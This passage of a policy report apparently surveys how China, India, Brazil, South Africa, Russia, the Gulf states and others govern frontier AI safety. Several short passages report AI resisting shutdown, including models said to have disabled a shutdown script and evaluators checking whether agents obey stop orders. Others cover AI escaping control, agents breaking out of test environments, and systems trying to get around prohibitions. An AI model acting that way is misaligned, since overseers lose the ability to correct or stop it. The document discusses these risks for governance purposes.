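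Public evidence of enforcement is stronger for ordinary harms than for extreme ones. Regulators can punish companies that break rules on content or labels. For loss of control, they have a framework, standards in preparation, and a 2025 guide from TC260 on classifying and responding to AI incidents. The guide does not explicitly cover frontier risks.

### What scientists say and what the state says

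Many of the clearest Chinese warnings come from scientists. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference that July that AI could escape control by improving itself. On the sidelines, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines, meaning things developers should never let AI do. AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* covers both the speech and the consensus. Zheng's access to the leadership makes his warning significant, but neither the speech nor the consensus committed the government to anything.

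The same group of scientists, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, met again in London in April 2026. In a statement reported by Tsinghua University (2026), the group warned that non-state attackers with limited skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Two months earlier, Tsinghua's security studies centre had discussed misuse by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a Swiss-based mediation group. The centre published its researchers' papers (2026) in Chinese in March, so the subject also has a domestic audience.

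Other bodies connect scientists with the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A standards group on AI safety first met in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs include an official from a police ministry research institute. Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries, AI Safety in China reported. Such a group can turn scientists' concerns into standards that companies have to take seriously.

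Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led another such effort, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as foreign universities. They judge crime, false information and failures of critical systems to be the most pressing dangers, and find that the conditions for a catastrophe remain poorly understood. They still want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down. These recommendations are considerably more specific than Xi's speeches, but the group writes that it does not speak for any country.

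State officials have spoken in more general terms. In early 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos against unrestrained AI competition, according to AI Safety in China. A later central government white paper named the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as a risk, apparently the first such document to do so. AI Safety in China noted that the white paper's sections on nuclear and biological issues did not mention AI, though other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI in connection with those issues.

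### Strategic interest

The Chinese government would have reasons to promote AI safety abroad even if it cared little about preventing catastrophe. Basu argues that it wants to spread a model of governance based on state control, and that its offers of training and technology help win support for that model. The American retreat from international AI institutions gives China an opportunity to do this. Basu thinks developing countries have so far taken up Chinese products and seminars without accepting the whole model.

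Open models serve Chinese interests as well. They win users abroad for Chinese companies that cannot easily buy the best American chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its account of how China is working around its shortage of computing power. A rule against releasing the weights of powerful models would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies keep their best models closed.

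Some Chinese experts would also rather discuss development. Before the New Delhi summit, Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology complained that global discussions had often fixated on security risks. In China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), Jiang said that the world should work out how to give all countries access to AI before discussing regulation. Jiang is an academic speaking in a state newspaper. Putting access before regulation is hard to reconcile with TC260's call for timely action against threats to human survival.

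None of this proves that the official concern is insincere. TC260 writes for Chinese companies and regulators, so its warnings are probably not meant to impress foreign governments, and its account of loss of control has become more detailed each year. A government that values political control also has its own reasons to fear systems that ignore orders. But China gives up fairly little by calling for restraint, because its models are some months behind the American ones and a limit at the frontier would bind American companies first. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a Chinese decision to withhold the weights of a leading model because it had failed a safety test, and to publish the result with the model named.

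## India, Brazil and South Africa: national policies and leaders' statements

India, Brazil and South Africa have no leading model, so they cannot show they are serious about safety by withholding one, as China could. They can write rules for foreign developers who sell to their citizens, learn to test models themselves, and press for limits abroad. By late 2026, none of the three had a law in force with duties specific to frontier models. Brazil had come closest to passing one, India had a safety institute, and South Africa's president had given the plainest warning about losing control of AI.

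### India's preference for voluntary measures

India's main AI policy document is the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, based the guidelines on seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". The committee saw no need for a separate AI law for now because existing laws already cover many harms. For example, using a cloned voice to trick someone out of money is fraud even if the law does not mention AI.

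This reasoning works when there is a victim, an offender and a court that can act afterwards. With frontier AI, the best time to intervene is before release, and the ministry has no clear legal power to demand test results from a developer in California or Hangzhou. It tried a similar measure in March 2024, when it told large platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. The 2025 guidelines rely on industry codes, transparency reports and complaint procedures. India does make binding rules where the harm is already visible. Since February 2026, for example, it has required platforms to label AI-generated content.

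The guidelines list loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The committee's main remedy is human oversight, which helps when a person has time to check a decision but helps little when a model hides what it is doing. The committee also wants a national database of AI incidents and a risk framework based on evidence of actual harm in India.

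The Indian committee leans towards waiting for evidence of actual harm before making rules. Such evidence is a good basis for rules on deepfakes or biased lending, which produce plenty of cases, but a catastrophe produces none until it is too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

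An AI Governance Group is meant to coordinate the ministries and regulators, with advice from an expert committee and technical work from the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, announced the institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, with a small centre inside the government's IndiaAI Mission and research projects at universities and other partners. Most early projects the mission funded under its safety programme dealt with deepfake detection, bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms. A project on attacking language models to find their weaknesses came closest to frontier testing.

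This structure costs little and draws on researchers who know India's languages, in which a model's safeguards may be weaker than in English. But testing whether a frontier model can help with a biological weapon requires a concentrated team, secure facilities and usually an agreement with the developer, which the Indian institute cannot insist on. The institute has better access to computing power than most. By late 2025 the mission offered researchers and start-ups subsidised use of about 38,000 AI chips, and India's membership of the US-led group Pax Silica may make chips easier to obtain. An Indian university could therefore test an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

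Vaishnaw went further than the guidelines in his foreword to the 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues, where he also tied safety to inclusion. He called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature". He singled out three of the practical approaches in the assessment, namely model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to add specified safeguards or hold a model back if it proves to have a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

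India does not require developers to make such a promise. Vaishnaw also wrote the foreword as host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where the assessment was on the programme, so its friendly tone is unsurprising. Still, he mentioned dangerous capabilities when he did not have to. The foreword is some evidence that the ministry understands frontier safety measures and does not object to them in principle, though it does not mention loss of control.

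Prime Minister Narendra Modi has sounded less worried. At the Paris AI summit he co-chaired in February 2025, he mentioned fears that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their own future. That November, at the Johannesburg summit of the G20 group of large economies, he called for a global compact on AI that would include human oversight, safety by design and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Such a compact could cover frontier AI, but most of the misuse he named was of a kind that already affects Indians.

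### Brazil's bill and its duties for general-purpose models

Brazil has chosen to regulate AI through legislation. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies may still change it.

The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk. It would ban uses with "excessive" risk, including social scoring by the state and autonomous weapons, and allow high-risk uses under conditions. For example, a company that screened job applicants with AI would have to assess the system's impact, test it for discrimination and let people challenge the result. Most other systems would face lighter duties.

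Classifying AI systems by use suits frontier models poorly, because the same model can draft a sick note or help plan a cyberattack. The Senate therefore added duties for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risks. If the model posed a "systemic risk", the developer would also have to document its tests, manage reasonably foreseeable risks and record any it could not remove. It would have to do all this before putting the model on the Brazilian market.

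The bill defines systemic risk by a model's possible effects on fundamental rights. A biological attack would surely qualify, since it threatens the right to life, but so might large-scale discrimination by a model. Senators did not create a separate category for weapons or loss of control, or set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. If a company's tests found that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company would have to document this and reduce the risk as far as technically feasible. Regulators would then decide whether that was enough.

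The data protection authority would coordinate the sector regulators. Companies would have to report serious incidents, including threats to life and critical infrastructure. The maximum fine for a violation would be 50 million reais (roughly nine million dollars), a small sum for the largest American developers. Regulators could also suspend a system, which would be a heavier penalty for these companies because they would lose a market of more than 200 million people.

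The bill stalled in 2026. In June, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, postponed the vote until he reached an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta had good reason to consult the senators, because the bill began in the Senate, which would have the final say on any changes the deputies made.

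By late August the election campaign was under way and Ribeiro was still the rapporteur, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). There is no sign that the bill became law before December. Narrower proposals may move faster. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate consumer rights bill in June. That bill covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination. These protections would help people denied loans by a bank's software, but they would do little about the most dangerous models.

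The government's spending plans have little to do with frontier safety either. The Brazilian AI Plan for 2024–2028 budgets about 23 billion reais, including almost 14 billion for innovation in business. Nearly six billion is for infrastructure, including a supercomputer that the government wants to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Regulation and governance get about 103 million reais, less than 0.5 per cent of the total. The supercomputer could run safety tests as well as train Portuguese-language models, but the testing would also need funding for staff.

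At international meetings, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva talks mainly about who owns AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, he warned of an oligopoly of knowledge controlled by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. At the 2025 BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, he said that AI must not become a privilege for a handful of countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's report on the summit's official site, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

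Lula is concerned about the concentration of AI in a few hands, which is a different danger from loss of control over AI systems. But external checks on the largest developers would help with both, and Brazil's Bill 2338 would introduce some.

### South Africa's draft policy and its withdrawal

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette on 10 April, with two months for public comment. The draft was withdrawn after sixteen days.

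According to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), News24 found that several academic journals cited in South Africa's draft AI policy did not exist, apparently because an AI system had invented them. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, checked and confirmed the problem. He called it more than a technical issue because it had damaged the draft's credibility, the government news service SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a gazette notice made it official a week later.

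The text is still the most detailed evidence of what South African officials had in mind. They presented it as a work in progress and deliberately left much of the wording open so that experts and companies could help complete it. They envisioned AI for inclusive growth, jobs, lower costs and "a developing Africa". They wanted to classify systems by potential harm, partly following the European Union's model, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as controlling water systems and energy grids.

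The officials proposed seven new bodies. A regulator would audit and certify AI systems, and an ombudsperson would hear complaints about automated decisions. An insurance fund, modelled on the one that compensates victims of road accidents, would pay people harmed by AI when nobody could establish who was liable. A National AI Safety Institute would work with similar bodies abroad, advance the science of AI safety, and write guidelines and playbooks. The proposal does not give it the power to demand a model from its developer.

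The passage closest to frontier AI is in a section on research and innovation. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote that some highly capable foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes) present "unpredictable risks" and require separate regulatory thresholds. It set no threshold and left the matter to further policy work.

Elsewhere in the draft, the department suggested that any legislation should first protect people at the application level, where AI affects their safety and rights most directly, and only later cover the underlying models and infrastructure. This is practical for a country that imports its models, because South African courts can enforce the law against a local bank more easily than against a developer in Beijing. But an audit of the bank's lending software will not show whether the underlying model can help someone build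 a weapon.

The draft also left a disagreement about sovereignty unresolved. It recommended foreign cloud services to save money and spare the country's strained electricity supply. Directly below, it recorded the opposing view that foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive data, and asked for plans to reduce dependence on American and Chinese hardware. A safety institute would face the same choice between renting computing power abroad quickly and waiting years for its own.

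The redraft has been slow. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, said the new version should set national standards on the ethical use of AI (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Those standards may or may not cover frontier safety. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027. The Cabinet is to receive it by then, months later than first promised, and public comment will follow, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). A final policy therefore looks unlikely before the middle of 2027.

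South African members of parliament are losing patience with the redraft of the AI policy. In November the officials in charge of it told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to discuss it (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). The members were by then considering a dedicated AI Act, which would take longer but could give a regulator enforceable powers that the policy alone could not.

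### The G20 text from Johannesburg

South Africa had more success with AI policy abroad than at home. As G20 president in 2025, it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November, although the United States, home to the leading AI developers, boycotted the summit.

The leaders supported safe, secure and trustworthy AI. They listed human oversight, fairness, transparency and privacy among the issues that governments must address. Their most concrete project was an AI for Africa initiative, intended to bring the continent more computing power, skills and representative data. They set no limits or testing requirements for frontier models. The result roughly matched what researchers who stress access and capacity-building had asked for, and several rich countries agreed to it.

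President Cyril Ramaphosa's own remarks were similarly general in 2025, but far more specific a year later. At the BRICS summit in Rio in July 2025, he welcomed a set of UN-endorsed political principles on AI as a "common value-driven approach", according to SAnews' *Call for inclusive multilateralism*.

### Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS

On 13 September 2026, Ramaphosa proposed to the BRICS leaders in New Delhi that they set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He said the mechanism should come with principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as capability increases, and simultaneous investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. The presidency published the speech as *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa*.

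He based the proposal on warnings from AI developers, who he said were describing systems capable of advanced cyber operations and of helping to develop biological weapons, and ultimately systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control". He agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority, as aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and banking already do. It makes sense that he relied on developers who had seen the models, because South Africa has no institute that could have reached such a judgement from its own tests.

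Ramaphosa wanted governance to advance as fast as AI does, and he told the leaders that they should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". He did not ask for a global slowdown, although allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a republished Daily Maverick article, presented his speech as an echo of some AI executives who were calling for one at the time. He mentioned South Africa's G20 presidency only in connection with disaster risk, which suggests that the AI proposal did not come from the Johannesburg declaration.

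Ramaphosa gave no details of how the parts would work. Scientific evaluation could mean reviewing the research, as Bengio and colleagues do, or testing the models. His comparison with pharmaceuticals suggests testing, because medicines regulators examine evidence on a drug before it goes on sale. Evaluators would then receive a model before release, try to get it to assist an attack or resist being switched off, and report the results to governments.

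Getting access to the models would be difficult. American developers have no duty to give BRICS testers access, and their government might well object. The mechanism could test open-weight models without permission, but only after their public release. It would depend mainly on Chinese companies for tests before release. China, like every member, could also block any design it disliked. One member would have to host the evaluators, and other members would then question the evaluators' independence.

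Principles of human control could require that operators can interrupt a system at any time, or that an AI agent gets a person's approval before it moves money or copies its own files. These principles are useful once somebody turns them into tests. Evaluators might give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway and check whether it obeys, then repeat the test in a case where stopping would make the task fail. China's cybersecurity standards committee has already cited reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, so the two governments have at least this problem in common to discuss.

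Ramaphosa may have had in mind something like incident reporting in aviation. When a part fails on one aircraft, the manufacturer and the authorities can warn every airline that flies the same type. For AI, governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. An agent that breaks out of a test environment without hurting anyone should probably count, since the next one might do damage. Governments would also need to set a reporting deadline and designate an office to receive the reports.

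Without a BRICS treaty, each member would need its own law to make reporting mandatory. Brazil's bill is the closest any of these three countries has come to such a law. Trust would also be a problem, since India, for instance, might hesitate to report a weakness in its power grid to an office it shared with China.

Safeguards that get stricter as a model becomes more capable work much like the if-then commitments in Vaishnaw's foreword. A model that knows no more biology than a textbook might need only ordinary filters. If it could guide a trained scientist through dangerous work, the developer might have to check users' identities, and if it could guide a novice, the developer might have to keep it off the market. Governments should decide which capabilities trigger which safeguards before the tests, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad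 result.

Identity checks would not work for open-weight models, so the plan conflicts with the BRICS open-source community that Xi Jinping proposed at the same summit. Members could combine the two by sharing every model that passed the evaluation, but China would have to accept that some of its models might fail.

Investment in "sovereign AI capacity" would fund computing power, data and skills in developing countries. Ramaphosa asked for this investment to come at the same time as the rules, so these countries would not have to accept rules now in return for a promise of help later. This partly answers the objection that safety rules lock in the current leaders in AI, and it gives poorer members a reason to support the rest of the package. Some of the money could be used to train evaluators. Ramaphosa also backed a gradual expansion of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries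 founded, but he did not suggest that it should fund AI.

The mechanism's membership is unclear. SAnews, South Africa's government news service, reported the speech under the headline *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), while Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) described a framework for BRICS countries. The difference matters because a body without the United States would not cover the strongest models.

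Ramaphosa named no host, budget or starting date, and no other member appears to have taken up the proposal by early December 2026. China, as the next chair, could put it on the agenda, but a mechanism that mostly tested Chinese models would be awkward for it. South Africa could strengthen its case by founding the safety institute proposed in its withdrawn draft, which would give it some evaluators of its own to offer.

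### Duties, tests and loss of control

| | India | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Guidelines of November 2025, not binding | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate only | Draft policy of April 2026, withdrawn |
| Duties for frontier models | Voluntary | Risk assessment, documented tests and incident reports, if the bill passes | None; the draft asked for thresholds but set none |
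| Means of testing a model | Safety institute with university partners and subsidised chips | Developers' own tests; a planned supercomputer | Safety institute on paper |
| Loss of control | Listed as a risk in the guidelines | Not named in the Senate's bill | Named by the president at BRICS in 2026 |

Of the three countries, South Africa speaks most clearly about loss of control but has the fewest means of dealing with it. A later president could drop Ramaphosa's proposal without consequence, whereas undoing Brazil's bill, once passed, would take another act of Congress. But the bill is mainly about rights, and a regulator would have to interpret "systemic risk" quite broadly to cover a model that evades its operators. India is between the two. It has named loss of control as a danger and has people who could study it, but it has not required any developer to cooperate with them.

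India, Brazil and South Africa have complementary strengths. If Brazil required developers to document their tests, Indian researchers could try to reproduce the results on open-weight models, and an arrangement like Ramaphosa's could pass the findings to other governments. The three countries already have their own forum, IBSA, which they founded in 2003. When its leaders met in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi said IBSA could contribute to norms for safe and trustworthy AI. Joint tests of open-weight models in Hindi, Portuguese and Zulu would be a modest first step and would not require American or Chinese consent.

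## Russia, the Gulf states and other emerging economies

The United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips in 2022, and Russia has since had to plan its AI policy without American cooperation. Its government now rewards models that Russians control. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are instead building very large data centres with American chips, on security terms that the United States sets. Most other emerging economies can afford neither approach, so they adapt foreign models and seek influence through regional organisations.

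### Russia's strategy and its first AI law

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019. Its principles include human rights, security, transparency and technological sovereignty, according to *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The strategy also discusses "strong" AI, which could solve varied tasks and adapt to new conditions as people do. It says such AI might bring harm as well as benefits, but does not elaborate.

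Putin signed about 40 pages of amendments in February 2024. They list restrictions by "unfriendly countries" among the causes of new challenges, the state news agency TASS reported, and add a definition of strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Point 19, which covers safety, rules out using AI to harm people deliberately and directs developers to keep the risk of other harm low, according to Kaspersky's *AI regulation in Russia* (2024). Developers' duties do not depend on whether their systems count as strong AI.

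In July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law, whose general provisions took effect on 1 September. It applies to large foundation models, which parliament defined as software with at least one billion parameters that can do many kinds of intellectual work at or above human level. The wording about human level recalls AGI, but the size threshold is low enough to include models that can run on a phone, while the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Parliament therefore did not single out the most capable models for special treatment.

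An earlier draft of Russia's AI law covered the whole AI market and allocated liability in detail. Deputies removed those parts, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), an analysis by a Russian law firm. The remaining text mostly grants privileges to two kinds of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". Russians must control the developer of either kind, and the data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

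A model counts as sovereign only if a Russian company controls every stage of its development and can repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may use open-source components as long as its developer determines its essential characteristics. This seems to allow adapted foreign models, which Russia needs. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that almost all of the country's major AI systems are based on foreign models.

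From March 2027, Russia will require developers of models with sovereign or national status to take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough documentation for others to assess whether the model is safe to use. A regulator could base safety tests on these requirements. But they do not apply to developers that never seek either status, and the authorities have yet to introduce penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

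The main incentive to seek the status is access to customers. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government may reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for sovereign or national models. Models already in use in a reserved sector by March 2027 can stay there until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color" to encourage its use in critical fields. This aim is industrial and cultural, and frontier AI safety would be at most a by-product.

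### What Putin and Russian diplomats say about dangerous AI

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He has since revised this view in a way that suits Russia, which is well behind in AI. At the AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, he argued that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable development, according to Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*.

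For years, Putin warned most often about foreign influence. In November 2023 he spoke against a Western monopoly on AI (Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023)). He complained that Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture and said that AI built to Western standards could be xenophobic (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*). Two years later he said that the state, the security services and the police should rely solely on Russian technology. He also told Russians to learn from countries where strict AI rules had held back new products (TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions — Putin* (2025)).

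In the 2026 speech, Putin gave the old worry a new technical basis. He cited "subliminal learning", in which one model passes its traits to another without anyone noticing, and said that a model trained on foreign values could influence millions of users (RT en Español's *Putin advierte sobre los peligros de la IA* (2026)). Experiments published in 2025 demonstrated the effect. A model trained only on number sequences from another model picked up that model's preference for owls, and harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, but only when both models had the same starting point. A Russian company that adapts a foreign model and trains it on answers from a closely related one would therefore have reason to worry. As a remedy, Putin asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more data so that models could learn Russian values (Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования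 ИИ против России* (2026)).

Putin also came close to describing loss of control. He said that AI systems are becoming smarter and more cunning and even try to get around prohibitions, so the state should define which steps an AI agent may not take without human control. The state broadcaster's report, Balakirev's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026), places these remarks in a passage about agents that make and carry out business deals, so Putin was probably thinking of an agent that signs a contract or moves money without permission. The same limits would be useful against an agent that copies itself to another server, but he did not mention that case.

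On misuse, Putin said that AI-related incidents had multiplied worldwide and that specialists called October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. He wanted better protection for the state, critical infrastructure, businesses and citizens (Rutkovskaya, 2026, *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ*). In the same speech he warned against excessive restrictions on AI. He did not propose a test that models would have to pass before release.

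Putin proposed updating Russia's national AI strategy, which runs to 2036, and approving a national action plan (Balakirev's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (2026)). If either document turns his remarks about agents into a binding requirement, they will matter much more than they do in a speech at a bank's conference.

Putin also said that Russia itself must define the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for its own foundation models. If the Russian government took this literally, it could still share incident reports or agree with other states on a list of dangers, but it would be unlikely to let a foreign institute decide whether a Russian model was safe. Russian diplomats have taken a similar position on international rules. When the UN Security Council first debated AI in July 2023, Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, questioned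 whether the Council should discuss AI and said that experts needed years to study it in specialised forums.

### Russia's military AI

Putin's call for human control over agents concerned civilian systems and does not indicate support for limits on weapons. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he linked AI to national defence and demanded that Russians develop and train foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposed a new treaty, and Russia has voted accordingly at the UN.

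Russia's 2026 AI law leaves state security, policing and counterterrorism to separate laws or presidential acts, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice*. Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, but its stated field is the economy, social services and public administration (Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026)). Russia therefore has no published safety rules for the AI systems that could do the most damage in a war that are comparable even to its modest civilian ones.

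### American chips in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but cannot make advanced chips. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the UAE as equating sovereignty with becoming a regional hub through foreign partnerships. The UAE's concentration of AI specialists grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025, the fastest rise in the world, yet the country still depends on others for chips and many of its models.

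In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded an AI company, HUMAIN, in the same month. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

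American officials mainly want to keep the chips and the models that run on them out of Chinese hands. G42 had sold its Chinese investments and promised to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The two companies also gave their governments a binding assurance on security.

These terms may restrain the Gulf states more than any declaration on AI, because breaking them would be expensive, whereas a government that ignores a summit declaration risks some embarrassment. If G42 let a banned customer rent its chips through a front company and American officials found out, they could refuse the next export licence. G42 would then be left with half-empty buildings and hardware that loses much of its value within a few years. The UAE's membership of the US-led group Pax Silica gives it another reason to keep to the terms.

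US leverage is limited. Washington wants Gulf investment and does not want Huawei to supply the region instead, so it may hesitate to cut anyone off. A later administration could also change the conditions, most of which are not public.

The export conditions do not replace frontier safety policy, because a Gulf company could meet all of them and still release an unsafe model of its own. Good data-centre security makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But the Commerce Department's announcement, which mentioned security and reporting, did not mention testing whether a model can evade its operators or help with a biological weapon.

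G42 went further on its own in February 2025, when it published a frontier safety framework that sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities and links them to stronger safeguards. The framework is a company promise, but G42 is unusually close to the state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE government's own 2024 AI charter covers safety and human oversight only in general terms.

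The Saudi AI company HUMAIN is not on METR's list of developers with a frontier AI safety policy. Saudi Arabia has AI ethics principles. In 2025 its regulator proposed a law that would let foreign governments keep data centres in the kingdom under their own legal systems. If it passes, a Saudi safety authority might have little power over some of the most capable models in the country.

### Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran

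Indonesia's national AI strategy covers 2020 to 2045 and ties AI to long-term development, public services and industry. It predates ChatGPT and concentrates on ethics, skills, data and research. It does not appear to mention loss of control or mass-casualty misuse.

Egypt's second AI strategy, adopted in January 2025, emphasizes "sovereign AI" and Arabic language models. It has no known passage on catastrophic risk, but the government's 2023 charter on responsible AI comes closer to the subject. Under the charter, people must make the final decisions and be able to modify, stop or retire an AI system. This is a sound principle against loss of control, although the charter is voluntary and was written for ordinary government and business systems.

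Ethiopia's Council of Ministers approved a national AI policy in June 2024, and a state institute founded in 2020 develops AI systems for farming, health and local languages. Ethiopia does not appear to have made any official statement on severe risk from frontier AI.

Iran approved a national AI document in 2024 that aims to make it one of the ten leading countries in the field. The document is a development plan and has no known provision on loss of control. That August, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei warned the cabinet that powerful states might one day set up an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and then decide which parts of the technology Iran could use. Advocates of international inspections for frontier AI often cite that agency as a model, so Iran's experience with nuclear inspectors may make its government less receptive to their proposals.

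### Africa's common texts and Kenya's tests

The African Union's executive council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Reducing risk is one of its five areas of work, alongside benefiting from AI, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and cooperating with other countries. The union asks its members to adopt technical standards for safe and secure systems, but it sets no thresholds for the most capable models and cannot compel them to follow the strategy.

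Almost fifty African countries endorsed a further declaration in Kigali in April 2025. They announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed by public, private and charitable sources, and an Africa AI Council. They also promised shared computing power, open data and common governance. The declaration commits its signatories to trustworthy AI in general terms, while its most specific promises are about money and capacity. The $60 billion was only a target in 2025, but if it is raised, some of the computing power it funds could be used to test models.

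Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya joined without a large institute of its own. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. They tried to obtain harmful answers about crime, private data and copyrighted material, and to trick the models into dropping their safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Testers in California could easily miss this weakness, and Kenya could help find it without having a frontier model or a supercomputer. The exercise did not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

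Kenya has modest resources. Cai and Guan count about 19 data centres there and put internet use at 35%. It still ranks 18th in the world for resilience in the government AI readiness index they use.

### ASEAN, Singapore, Chile and Mexico

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024. The guide is mainly for companies and covers fairness, transparency, security and how closely people should supervise AI systems. A 2025 supplement on generative AI covers harms that these systems already cause, such as false answers, deepfakes, privacy violations and bias.

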